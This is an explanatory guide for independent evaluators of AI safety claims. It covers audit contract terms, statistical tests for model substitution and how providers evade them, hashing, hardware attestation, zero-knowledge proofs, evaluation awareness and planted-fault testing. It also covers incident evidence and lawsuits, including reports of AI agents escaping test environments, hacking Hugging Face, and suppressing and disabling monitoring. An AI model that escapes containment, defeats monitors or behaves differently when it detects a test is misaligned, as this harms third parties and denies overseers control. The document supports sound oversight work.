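An evaluator has the most bargaining power before the developer announces her visit. She should get these terms in writing by then:

| Term | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact claims, models and dates she will assess | The developer could otherwise answer a bad finding by saying that it concerned a different model |
| A number of working days, counted from the day her access works | Technical delays would otherwise come out of her testing time |
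| Random samples that she draws herself from the original records | Whoever picks the sample can leave out the route where the filter wasn't running |
| Private conversations with any relevant employee, including those who approach her | With an approved list, the developer chooses the witnesses |
| A named person who must sign or refuse each attestation by a set date, and her right to report refusals | The developer could otherwise delay an awkward answer until after publication |
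| A short list of grounds for redaction, a deadline, and her right to mark each one and explain its effect | Readers need to know whether the missing text supported the conclusion |
| Permission to publish the terms themselves | A contract that is itself confidential would stop her from explaining the limits of her work |
| Payment that doesn't depend on the findings, and a list of all other business between the two organisations | Readers can then judge her independence for themselves |
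| Protection from lawsuits and loss of funding over honest findings | She might otherwise soften a conclusion without anyone asking her to |
| Direct contact with the board | If she finds an urgent danger, the people who can stop a release should hear it from her |
| Time to retest any fixes | She would otherwise have to report them as unverified |
| A list of changes that would make her findings out of date | The developer could otherwise keep quoting them after replacing the model or loosening the filter |

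She probably won't get all twelve, and she should accept narrower access before she gives up the right to describe it. An evaluator who saw only one training run, and says so, gives the public a small but usable piece of evidence. If she sees everything but the developer can remove her conclusions without a trace, readers can't tell whether the developer edited a favourable report. She should turn down an agreement on those terms, or agree only to give private advice that the developer can't cite as independent verification.

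## Checking that the system tested is the system in use

Even an evaluator with deep access examines only particular versions of a model, and the developer could later serve the public a different one. Her findings apply to the public system only if the released version is the one she tested, the reported test ran on that version, and the model behaves with the public as it did in the test.

Any of these conditions can fail on its own. In the biology example, the developer might test one checkpoint and release a cheaper one. It might publish 1,990 refusals that came from an earlier model. Or it might release the same model it tested, but the model might refuse less often when a request comes from an ordinary user.

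### Comparing the answers of two versions

Companies that run AI models may switch versions just to save money. One common method is *quantisation*, which means storing the model's numbers with fewer digits so that it needs less computing power. Customers may not notice, because the model still answers fluently. An evaluator can't detect a switch by checking whether two answers to the same prompt match, because a model normally chooses each word partly at random. She has to compare many answers from each version.

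Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. It works roughly as follows:

1. The evaluator chooses 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues used the openings of Wikipedia passages in five languages and asked the model to continue them.
2. She collects about ten answers per prompt from a reference copy of the model and ten from the service she is checking, or 250 from each. Each answer is at most 50 *tokens* long, a token being a word or part of a word.
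3. She takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token.
4. She averages these counts for pairs from the reference copy, pairs from the service, and mixed pairs.
5. She shuffles the answers between the two collections many times, recalculating each time, to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

The quantity she calculates is:

difference = average within reference + average within service − 2 × average between them

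If both collections come from the same model, answers from different collections should match about as often as answers from the same collection, so the difference should be close to zero. Suppose answers match at 12 positions on average within each collection but at only 11 between them. The difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 11) = 2. If only eight of 1,000 shuffles give a difference at least that large, chance is a poor explanation.

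In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantisation or a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text's source. It was much less likely to detect a slight reduction in numerical precision. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, using a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. Each check cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the services differed from the models Meta had published.

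A difference doesn't show that a company cheated, since a software error could also cause one. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, had co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The team disclosed this connection and said it shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

Outsiders rarely have a reference copy of a private model. But an evaluator can collect 250 answers from the checkpoint she tests, then compare them with the public system's answers to the same prompts after release. If she repeats the comparison weekly for 26 weeks, with a 1% false-alarm rate each time, she has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.99²⁶) of at least one false alarm. She should therefore confirm any alarm with new samples before reporting it.

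### What defeats the comparison

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same test to providers that want to avoid detection. When a quantised model supplied 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance. On smaller models, it rarely detected even a complete switch. That is much worse than Gao's median of 77%, so an evaluator should measure the test's power on the model she is checking.

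A provider can also detect prompts that resemble an audit, send those to the genuine model and send the rest to the cheaper one. Asking a model to identify itself is even less reliable, because an instruction from the provider can change its answer. Honest differences between providers also complicate these checks. Cai and colleagues set models to always choose the most likely token, which should make the answers repeatable. Yet across 100 prompts, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from copies the researchers ran themselves.

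*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) presents a newer test that handles both problems better. The test runs a separate copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each of the service's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest choices by the service, such as making the model's wording more varied, tend to shift the scores of all the answers together. The test adjusts for that shift, then counts the answers that remain very surprising.

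With 200 requests and one answer in ten coming from a substitute, the new test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate on 26 honest services was at most 6.9%. Adapted versions of two older tests, including Gao's, never detected a 10% substitution in the settings where the company compared them. But under conditions like those of ordinary use, the new test never detected an older release of the same model supplying 10% of the answers when that release came from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. The test also requires a copy of the advertised model, which an outsider won't have for most leading systems.

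Passing such a test is weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao's test on unofficial resellers of AI models, cautions that passing doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the samples tested.

### Questions the developer can recognise

If a developer can recognise an auditor's prompts, it can fit its system to them and let the system behave differently on other prompts. This weakens any audit, including checks of which model is in use.

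How much this check matters depends on how flexible the system is. Suppose a bank's program approves every loan applicant who earns more than a certain amount. If it rejects someone earning £29,900 and approves someone earning £30,000, an auditor can work out its answer for almost everyone else, and the bank can't change those answers without contradicting the two it gave.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, looked for questions that would constrain a program enough that a company couldn't keep its audit answers the same while treating other people differently. But Godinot and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if a company's models can fit any data, no way of choosing questions does better than picking them at random. Both studies dealt with measures of fairness, but the second result probably applies to safety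 tests of language models too, because these models are extremely flexible.

Testing with secret, randomly chosen prompts solves part of the problem. If the developer can't tell which prompts an evaluator will draw from a large pool, it has to prepare for the whole pool. If the system would fail on 1% of the pool, 300 random prompts would reveal at least one failure about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The evaluator should send the prompts through ordinary customers' accounts, because the developer could recognise her own account, and retire each prompt after using it.

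Randomness can't make up for a poor pool, however, such as one that contains only single questions.

### Committing to a version with a hash

An evaluator with access to the files can check whether two versions are identical by comparing their *cryptographic hashes*. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single number in it gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. A developer can commit to a version of its model before a test by publishing the hash, without revealing anything useful about the model.

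In the biology example, the evaluator needs hashes of everything that affects the answers, including the model, the filter and the standing instructions. If she works inside the company, she can calculate the hashes herself on the machine that runs the test. After the release, she can calculate them again on a random selection of the machines that serve the public. Harmless updates also change the hashes, so the developer has to record and explain each update.

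A published hash doesn't show which model produced a test result. The developer could publish the hash of its new model beside the refusal count of an old one. An evaluator who didn't watch the test needs evidence that the hashed model produced the result, which specialised hardware or mathematics can provide.

### Running the test on hardware that reports what it ran

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't inspect or alter. In *hardware attestation*, the processor signs a report of which program it loaded, using a secret key built into the chip. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes this as a way to prove to someone who can't examine the machine that a program is running as expected. Unlike a company attestation, it doesn't depend on the developer's word.

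Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used such hardware to let a developer and an evaluator run a test without trusting each other:

1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. A protected machine starts from publicly available software, and its processor signs a report of what it loaded.
3. The developer and the evaluator check that report. The developer then sends its model in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with her test. Neither can see what the other sent.
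4. The machine runs the test and produces a single score. The processor signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and the machine publishes it in a public log.
5. When a member of the public later sends a prompt, another protected machine checks that its model matches the hash in the log. It returns the answer with a signed statement that the answer came from that model.

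Steps 1 to 4 establish that the test ran on a particular model, and step 5 establishes that the public is using the same model. The developer also never sees the questions, so it can't train its model on them.

The prototype ran a quantised Llama model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on ordinary processors at only 1.84 tokens per second. A graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that normally runs AI models, generated 202 tokens per second without the protection. The prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12.

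Most of that gap comes from the ordinary processors rather than the protection. When Cai and colleagues ran a similar-sized model on a GPU with built-in protection, it produced only 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 requests at once, and 15% fewer with a single request.

Adoption is a bigger obstacle than speed. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such service, and that none of the four vendors it examined offers GPU attestation to customers who use its models. By its estimate, they could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, says that attestation on AI chips still needs research before governments can rely on it. Everyone involved also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of protected hardware.

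### Proving a result without revealing the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a calculation is correct while keeping some of the numbers in it secret. A developer can use one to prove that a model with a particular hash produced a particular answer, while keeping the model private. The evaluator checks the proof on her own computer and doesn't have to trust the developer's hardware.

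*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to whole tests. The developer converts its model into a list of equations that any correct run must satisfy, and publishes the model's hash. It runs the model on each test question and produces a proof that the equations hold. It can then publish all the proofs, or combine them into one that reveals only the overall score. Later, a user who doubts an answer can challenge the developer to prove that the same model produced it.

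Random challenges make verification practical, because the developer has to prove only that the challenged answers came from the tested model. If 1% of public answers come from another model, 300 random challenges have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. The user doesn't need to notice anything odd about the text, since the developer won't be able to produce the proof for an answer from another model.

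In 2024, even a tiny model took a very long time to check. The largest language model that South and colleagues tested had 250,000 parameters, and proving each token took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes. If the model in the biology example were that small and its answers were 100 tokens long, one machine would need more than 17 years to prove all 2,000 answers.

#### What the 2026 systems can prove

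On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), they tested it on a Llama model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. One GPU can prove about 110 tokens per second, and anyone can check a proof in about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor. At that speed, 2,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would take about five hours to prove.

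These proofs still require 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing of the same text. They also cover a modified version of the model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), this version uses only whole-number arithmetic, picks its words in a fixed way, and handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than many real conversations contain.

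Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 replies from the ordinary version with the choices of the whole-number version, and no reply matched throughout. A developer would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to the public or accept a looser check that allows some differences. Anthropic hasn't announced plans to use FlashProve in its own products.

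A rival system called Sable makes different compromises. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Sable covers the whole reply, including any random choice of words. It can also show that nobody cut the reply short, which Solberg says FlashProve can't. But each proof reveals a little about the model, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to expose a private one, so Sable suits models that are already public.

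*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that is faster but less certain than a full proof. The provider commits to a record of the whole calculation and then reveals only small, randomly chosen parts of it. On a model with seven billion parameters, this took milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof by an older method. A single check can miss a substitution, so an evaluator would have to repeat the check.

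| System | Largest language model tested | Cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits, 2025 | 8 billion parameters | About 48 times the price per token of an ordinary GPU | Users must trust the chip's manufacturer |
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes per token | Too slow for any useful language model |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion parameters | 70 to 95 times the GPU time | Short texts and a modified model |
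| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times the computing time | Proofs gradually reveal a private model |

#### A proven score from a poor test

All these methods prove that a particular computation ran, but they don't show whether the test was any good. South and colleagues concede that such a proof is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". In the biology example, the developer could prove that its grading program marked 1,990 of its model's answers as refusals. If that program counts partial answers as refusals, the proof would still be valid, but the 1,990 would include those mistakes.

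An evaluator should therefore improve the test before she asks for a proof of its result. Until such proofs are practical for the leading models, she can get much of the benefit by watching the test run, calculating the hashes herself and checking them again after the release.

### Whether the model behaves the same outside the test

Even if the developer tests and releases exactly the same model, the model may behave differently in the two settings. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. By spring 2025, researchers were finding that models could detect tests with high accuracy, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights May 25*, a digest of new papers.

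To measure how well a model can tell tests from real use, researchers can show it a mixture of records from both and ask which are which. Suppose it labels 80 of 100 test records and 20 of 100 real ones as tests. It is then right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But if all the test records involve the same invented company, the model may be relying on that detail alone. The score would then depend as much on the records as on the model, and a more realistic set might give 60%.

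A model that can recognise a test when asked might not consider whether it is being tested otherwise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether a model can tell tests from real use and whether it tends to do so unprompted. Researchers can look for this tendency in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

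The UK AI Security Institute placed models in a simulated job as a research assistant at a leading AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. It also ran real tasks through its test software. The institute reports that models couldn't reliably tell these runs from the original records of real use, so the software itself wasn't revealing that they were being tested. They could still recognise the invented safety scenarios to some extent.

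The institute found no sabotage by the three Anthropic models it reported on. This is encouraging, but it would be stronger evidence if the models couldn't recognise the scenarios at all.

#### How much recognition changes the result

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Suppose a model misbehaves in six of 500 scenarios, or 1.2%. In 200 of the 500, it writes that it might be in a test, and it behaves well every time. All six failures come from the other 300, a rate of 2%. The 2% figure may be closer to the rate in real use, where models presumably suspect a test less often. However, the 200 scenarios may also have been easier to handle well, so the evaluator can't attribute the whole difference to recognition.

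As with Volkswagen's cars, she can learn more by changing the test conditions. For example, she could run the same scenarios with more realistic names, files and dates and see whether the model misbehaves more often.

An evaluator could also test the whole public system by writing 400 new prompts, sending a random half through the developer's official testing channel and the rest through ordinary customers' accounts, and comparing the results. Suppose the system refuses 198 of 200 prompts (99%) through the official channel and 182 of 200 (91%) through the customers' accounts. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The developer might be serving the public a different model or using different filter settings, or the model might have detected the test. If matching hashes rule out the first two explanations, the third becomes the most likely.

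### Testing the assessment on planted faults

Running a test on one model trained to scheme shows only whether the test can catch that model. To calculate how far a clean result supports the developer's claim, the evaluator needs the assessment's *detection probability*, the chance that it reports a problem if one exists.

An assessor can estimate her probability of detecting a fault by having a separate team train faults into copies of the model. Suppose the team gives her 20 copies in random order, ten with a planted fault, such as a tendency to conceal mistakes, and ten without. She assesses all 20 in the usual way without knowing which are which. If she reports a problem in six of the ten faulty copies and one of the ten sound ones, her estimated detection probability is 60% and her estimated false-alarm rate is 10%.

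With so few copies, both figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the detection probability runs from about 26% to 88%. Finding 12 of 20 faulty copies would still leave a range of about 36% to 81%. Training and assessing each copy also takes time, which an evaluator with a week of access doesn't have.

Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than ones that arise naturally. Training a model on a few hundred examples of concealment may create an obvious habit, whereas a fault that develops over months of ordinary training might appear only in unusual situations. The evaluator should ask for several kinds of fault, made by different teams using different methods, and report the detection probability for each. If she catches nine of ten copies that conceal mistakes but only two of ten that sabotage research, reporting only the 55% average would hide the most important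 weakness, her failure to detect most of the sabotage.

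## Using evidence the developer does not choose to give

An evaluator whose assessment misses most planted sabotage needs evidence from other sources. Some comes from people the developer doesn't control, such as the owner of a website that an AI agent broke into, an employee who talks to a regulator, or a government lawyer who can compel the developer to hand over records.

### Why an outside report can count for more than a test result

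Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests and publishes five results. A safe system would pass all ten and an unsafe one only five, so the developer could publish five passes in either case, and readers could not tell from them whether the system is safe. If someone outside the developer reports that the system broke into her company's computers, the developer did not choose to release that information. Readers learn more from her report than from the five passes, provided it is true.

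Outside evidence is much more useful for refuting a safety claim than for supporting it. One confirmed escape disproves the claim that a developer's agents cannot leave their test environment, but a year without reports doesn't prove it, because victims may not have noticed anything or may not have known whose agents they were dealing with.

Evidence from outsiders is selective too. A state that sues a company cites the records that help its case, and journalists hear mostly from unhappy staff. For each piece of evidence, the evaluator should write down who first noticed the problem, who decided to make it public and what that person stood to gain.

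### Incidents that other people notice

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff didn't realise their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 that unknown AI models had hacked it. This is strong evidence against any claim that OpenAI's monitoring would reliably catch an escape. It doesn't show how often the monitoring worked, because nobody outside OpenAI can count the escapes it stopped.

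The incident also led OpenAI to acknowledge that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This points to an implementation failure as the cause.

On 29 July, the outside testing company Irregular told OpenAI about another incident, in which an incorrectly set up test environment had let OpenAI's models reach the public internet, although their instructions said they had no access to it. Meta and Anthropic also disclosed that their models had broken into real companies during tests involving Irregular, which says it has since fixed the problems. A contractor's mistake contributed to several of these incidents, so an evaluator shouldn't count each one as a separate failure of a developer's own containment. But a developer that promises to contain its models is still responsible for the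 contractors it uses.

Reuters reports that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed escapes weeks or months afterwards, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised in it to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

An evaluator can use what outsiders find to estimate how much is missing from a developer's own list. Suppose the developer lists 30 incidents in a year. Researchers who haven't seen the list find 12, and six of those are on it. The list therefore contains half of what the researchers found. If it also contains half of all incidents, the total is about 60:

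estimated total = developer's incidents × outsiders' incidents / incidents on both lists = 30 × 12 / 6 = 60

Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. It assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. If both groups mostly notice large, disruptive incidents, the true total is higher than 60. The estimate is also very rough because only six incidents appear on both lists.

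In the biology example, suppose police arrest a man who was trying to grow a pathogen and find that the released system had answered his questions. The developer can no longer claim that its safeguards stop every dangerous exchange. But the police can't tell how far he would have got with a search engine. The restated goal compares success rates, so one case can't show that the developer failed to meet it. The evaluator should find out which safeguard failed, add similar requests to her test and check whether the study's participants used the same route.

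### What staff can reveal

Employees can say what a company knew and when, which an incident by itself rarely shows. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident". Its staff were reportedly "unsurprised" by what happened to Hugging Face. If that is accurate, the company can't easily argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

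Staff have also described rushed testing. In 2024, sources told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had squeezed its testing of GPT-4o into a single week, according to Futurism. A year later, City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* relayed another *Financial Times* report that testers sometimes got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. These similar accounts make it more likely that short testing periods were a pattern. They don't show that the models were unsafe, because hurried testing can still produce correct results.

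An evaluator should trace each account to its original source. Ten articles that repeat one newspaper's anonymous source amount to one piece of evidence. She should also separate what a person saw from what that person fears. If an engineer reports that a safety filter was off on 12 April, she can check the logs. Current and former OpenAI employees have warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. That forecast may be well informed, but it isn't evidence that a particular safeguard failed.

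A lack of complaints from staff proves little if they are afraid to speak. California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, and OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff may have made their former colleagues more cautious. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General invited anyone with relevant information to contact his department directly, which gives employees a way to report a problem without telling the company.

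### Records obtained by legal order

Officials can ask for complete records instead of relying on what a witness remembers. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) describes an early August letter in which 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI to keep everything related to the Hugging Face intrusion. Such a letter makes deleting the records legally risky, but it doesn't give anyone access to them. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena, which is a legal demand for information. California served its own around the end of September. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that a subpoena doesn't mean investigators have found a violation.

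If a lawsuit goes ahead, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, a process called *discovery*. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho said in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that this could produce a fuller account of what happened. But a settlement could end the process before the public sees anything, and even complete discovery wouldn't recover a test result that nobody wrote down.

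Florida's separate lawsuit over ChatGPT shows how little an outsider knows before that stage. The Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. Everything else in the complaint is alleged "upon information and belief", meaning the state believes it but does not claim to have observed it directly.

### What new laws let governments demand

Governments can now ask developers for information before an incident occurs. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent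 danger of death or serious injury.

The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that hasn't noticed an escape doesn't have to report it. The law's definition of an incident, as enacted, is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents could break into a company's computers without injuring anyone, and the break-in could fall outside the definition. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so an independent evaluator may never see them.

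The law's ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk as well as compliance with the framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose the developer in the biology example honestly relies on its 99.5% refusal rate and says that its model gives no meaningful help, but a later study finds a nine-point difference. The statement was false, but the developer didn't break this rule if relying on the refusal rate was reasonable at the time. If its own specialists had already reported dangerous answers among the refusals, the exception would be much harder to use.

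The law bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage the most serious safety risks when they report a substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for these reports. An engineer in another department might have to rely on California's general protections for whistleblowers. Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which limits what outside groups can do. In February, a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT‑5.3‑Codex. Fortune reported that OpenAI believed it had complied.

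The European Union gives officials more direct power over models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who can demand what | Highest penalty | Does it reach the safety goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | Only if the framework promises that outcome, or the developer misleads people about catastrophic risk |
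| European Union, AI Act | The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and order a developer to reduce risks | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partly, because it can test for serious risks, though against the Act's requirements and not the developer's own goal |
| New York, RAISE Act | A state office receives information about safety plans, and reports within 72 hours of a developer determining that an incident occurred; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Mostly disclosure |

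Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. These could give better evidence of whether a safety goal is being met than incident reports do, if auditors examine whether safeguards work and not just whether the paperwork exists. As with the Gujarat audits, their value depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor.

Signatories to the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. But the Accord is nonbinding, as NPR notes, and President Trump presented it as a way for companies to "self-police". Nobody can use it to obtain records or fine a company that ignores it. It still gives an evaluator a specific promise to check, and she can ask each signatory for its auditor's name and terms. Some members of Congress have proposed a law that would require independent security audits of the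 most powerful models.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It was the first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by AI agents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Its caption doesn't cite SB 53, though California can use breaches of other laws to show unfair competition.

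The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests its models. The table lists the main assurances as the complaint describes them, alongside evidence from the complaint and from Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA*, which summarises the rest of the filing.

| Assurance, as the state describes it | Evidence the state cites | What an evaluator would still need |
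|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight | An agent on the internet on 26 May, a monitoring alert on 27 June and a service failure on 4 July, after which tests resumed on 7 July without closer monitoring | All the other alerts from those weeks, and what staff did about them |
| Its test environments were secure enough to prevent real damage | The Hugging Face attack, and access to other outside systems, including Australian government sites | The number of tests OpenAI ran, and how it defined an escape |
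| It monitored its models robustly | OpenAI didn't follow agents' written reasoning live during training, though it did for models its employees used | The original wording of the promise, and whether it covered training |

The complaint's introduction mostly paraphrases these assurances, so the evaluator should find OpenAI's original statements before judging them. For example, "we monitor every training run in real time" is a much stronger promise than "we monitor our models."

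How damning the three warning signs are depends on how many other alerts staff received in those six weeks. If there were no others, ignoring these three would be hard to defend. If staff had received 500 similar alerts and 497 were harmless, the problem would be a monitoring system that made the important ones hard to find. OpenAI would still have failed to maintain effective oversight, but the remedy would be different.

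#### The 80 incidents and the subpoena dispute

California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Clubic reports that the company had made only 27 such incidents public. If all 27 are among the 80, outsiders knew about a third of them at most. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the 80 are cases the company reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. The number is comparable with another developer's total only if both companies used the same definition and searched equally hard.

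The two sides also disagree about the state's access to records. According to Clubic, the state says OpenAI answered its subpoena demands with a 14-page letter and no documents, then supplied some public material and redacted correspondence. OpenAI denies stonewalling and told Myrow it had briefed the attorney general's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can give many briefings without handing over original records. OpenAI may have legal reasons to withhold some documents, so an evaluator shouldn't treat a refusal as proof of guilt. But the evaluator also can't assume the missing documents support the company.

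The Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the evidence Bonta cited included OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure is unusually credible because OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem. It shows that the agents could defeat some of the monitoring, but not how often they did.

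Clubic also relays a claim about OpenAI's response to another escape on 20 September. Five days later, the company announced that it was suspending training, without giving a date for resuming. The state alleges that the suspension ended on 1 October, six days later. An outsider couldn't have learned this from the announcement. To judge whether OpenAI resumed too soon, she would also need to know what it fixed in those six days.

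#### OpenAI's reply and what a court could decide

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. OpenAI also said it had not found another incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

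The incidents at Meta and Anthropic support the first point. They are a good reason for California to examine other developers, but they don't make OpenAI's statements about its own testing more accurate. The published reports are better evidence of openness, but they came after the attack and can't show that earlier assurances were true.

No court has tested California's allegations, and no ruling in the case appeared to have been reported by early December. Until there is one, an evaluator should say whether each claim she uses is confirmed, the state's account or an inference. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents attacked Hugging Face. The figure of more than 80 is the state's account of what OpenAI told it. Bonta's claim that the attack resulted from a culture of putting growth before safety is an inference, which internal messages and sworn testimony might support or undermine.

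Even a court ruling might not settle whether OpenAI met a safety goal. A court could decide the unfair competition claim by asking whether the company's statements were misleading. The nuisance claim comes closer to the question of actual safety, since California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. But a court could find the risk unacceptable without deciding whether OpenAI had met its own standard.

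The state wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. Another way of counting, such as by the number of customers misled, could produce a much larger figure. An order for better monitoring would matter more to an evaluator, because she could later check whether OpenAI had obeyed it.

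Other states are using consumer law to challenge safety claims. Eight sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Florida, which had sued in June, is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Florida has also asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless a third party oversees that work.

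### The drawbacks of incidents and liability

Incidents come too late to guide many decisions. Eight weeks passed between the first warning sign California cites and OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. A board deciding whether to release a model can't wait that long for someone else to discover a problem, and in biology the first clear incident could be a disaster. Evaluators should therefore also collect near misses, such as a dangerous conversation that the filter missed but an employee stopped. Near misses are more common, but the developer usually controls the records.

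The legal process is even slower. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating the whole industry, and Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. By the time officials publish their findings, the developer may have replaced the model and the safeguards.

Liability adds to the pressure on developers to make vaguer promises, since promising "appropriate monitoring" is legally safer than promising 96% coverage. Developers may also publish fewer incidents, or even stop keeping records that a court could demand, after seeing California use OpenAI's own disclosures against it.

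SB 53's good-faith exception reduces this problem by protecting a developer whose specific claim was wrong but based on reasonable evidence. Lawmakers could also require numerical targets and penalise developers more heavily for hiding a missed target than for reporting it promptly. The developer in the biology example would then have a reason to publish the 96% figure and to tell the evaluator when coverage fell below it.

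## Calculating how far the results support the goal

A developer that publishes all its results honestly still hasn't shown how likely its system is to meet the goal. An evaluator can estimate this, and most of the arithmetic is simple. She should first account for chance, because a different set of prompts would have given a slightly different score.

### How far luck could change the figures

In the biology example, the model answered 10 of 2,000 dangerous prompts, or 0.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.24% to 0.92%. If the true rate were 0.92%, the model would answer 10 or fewer prompts in only about one in 40 tests of this size, and it would answer 10 or more equally rarely if the true rate were 0.24%.

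Suppose the model had refused all 2,000. If it answers a proportion p of such prompts, the chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives, approximately:

highest plausible failure rate = 3 / n

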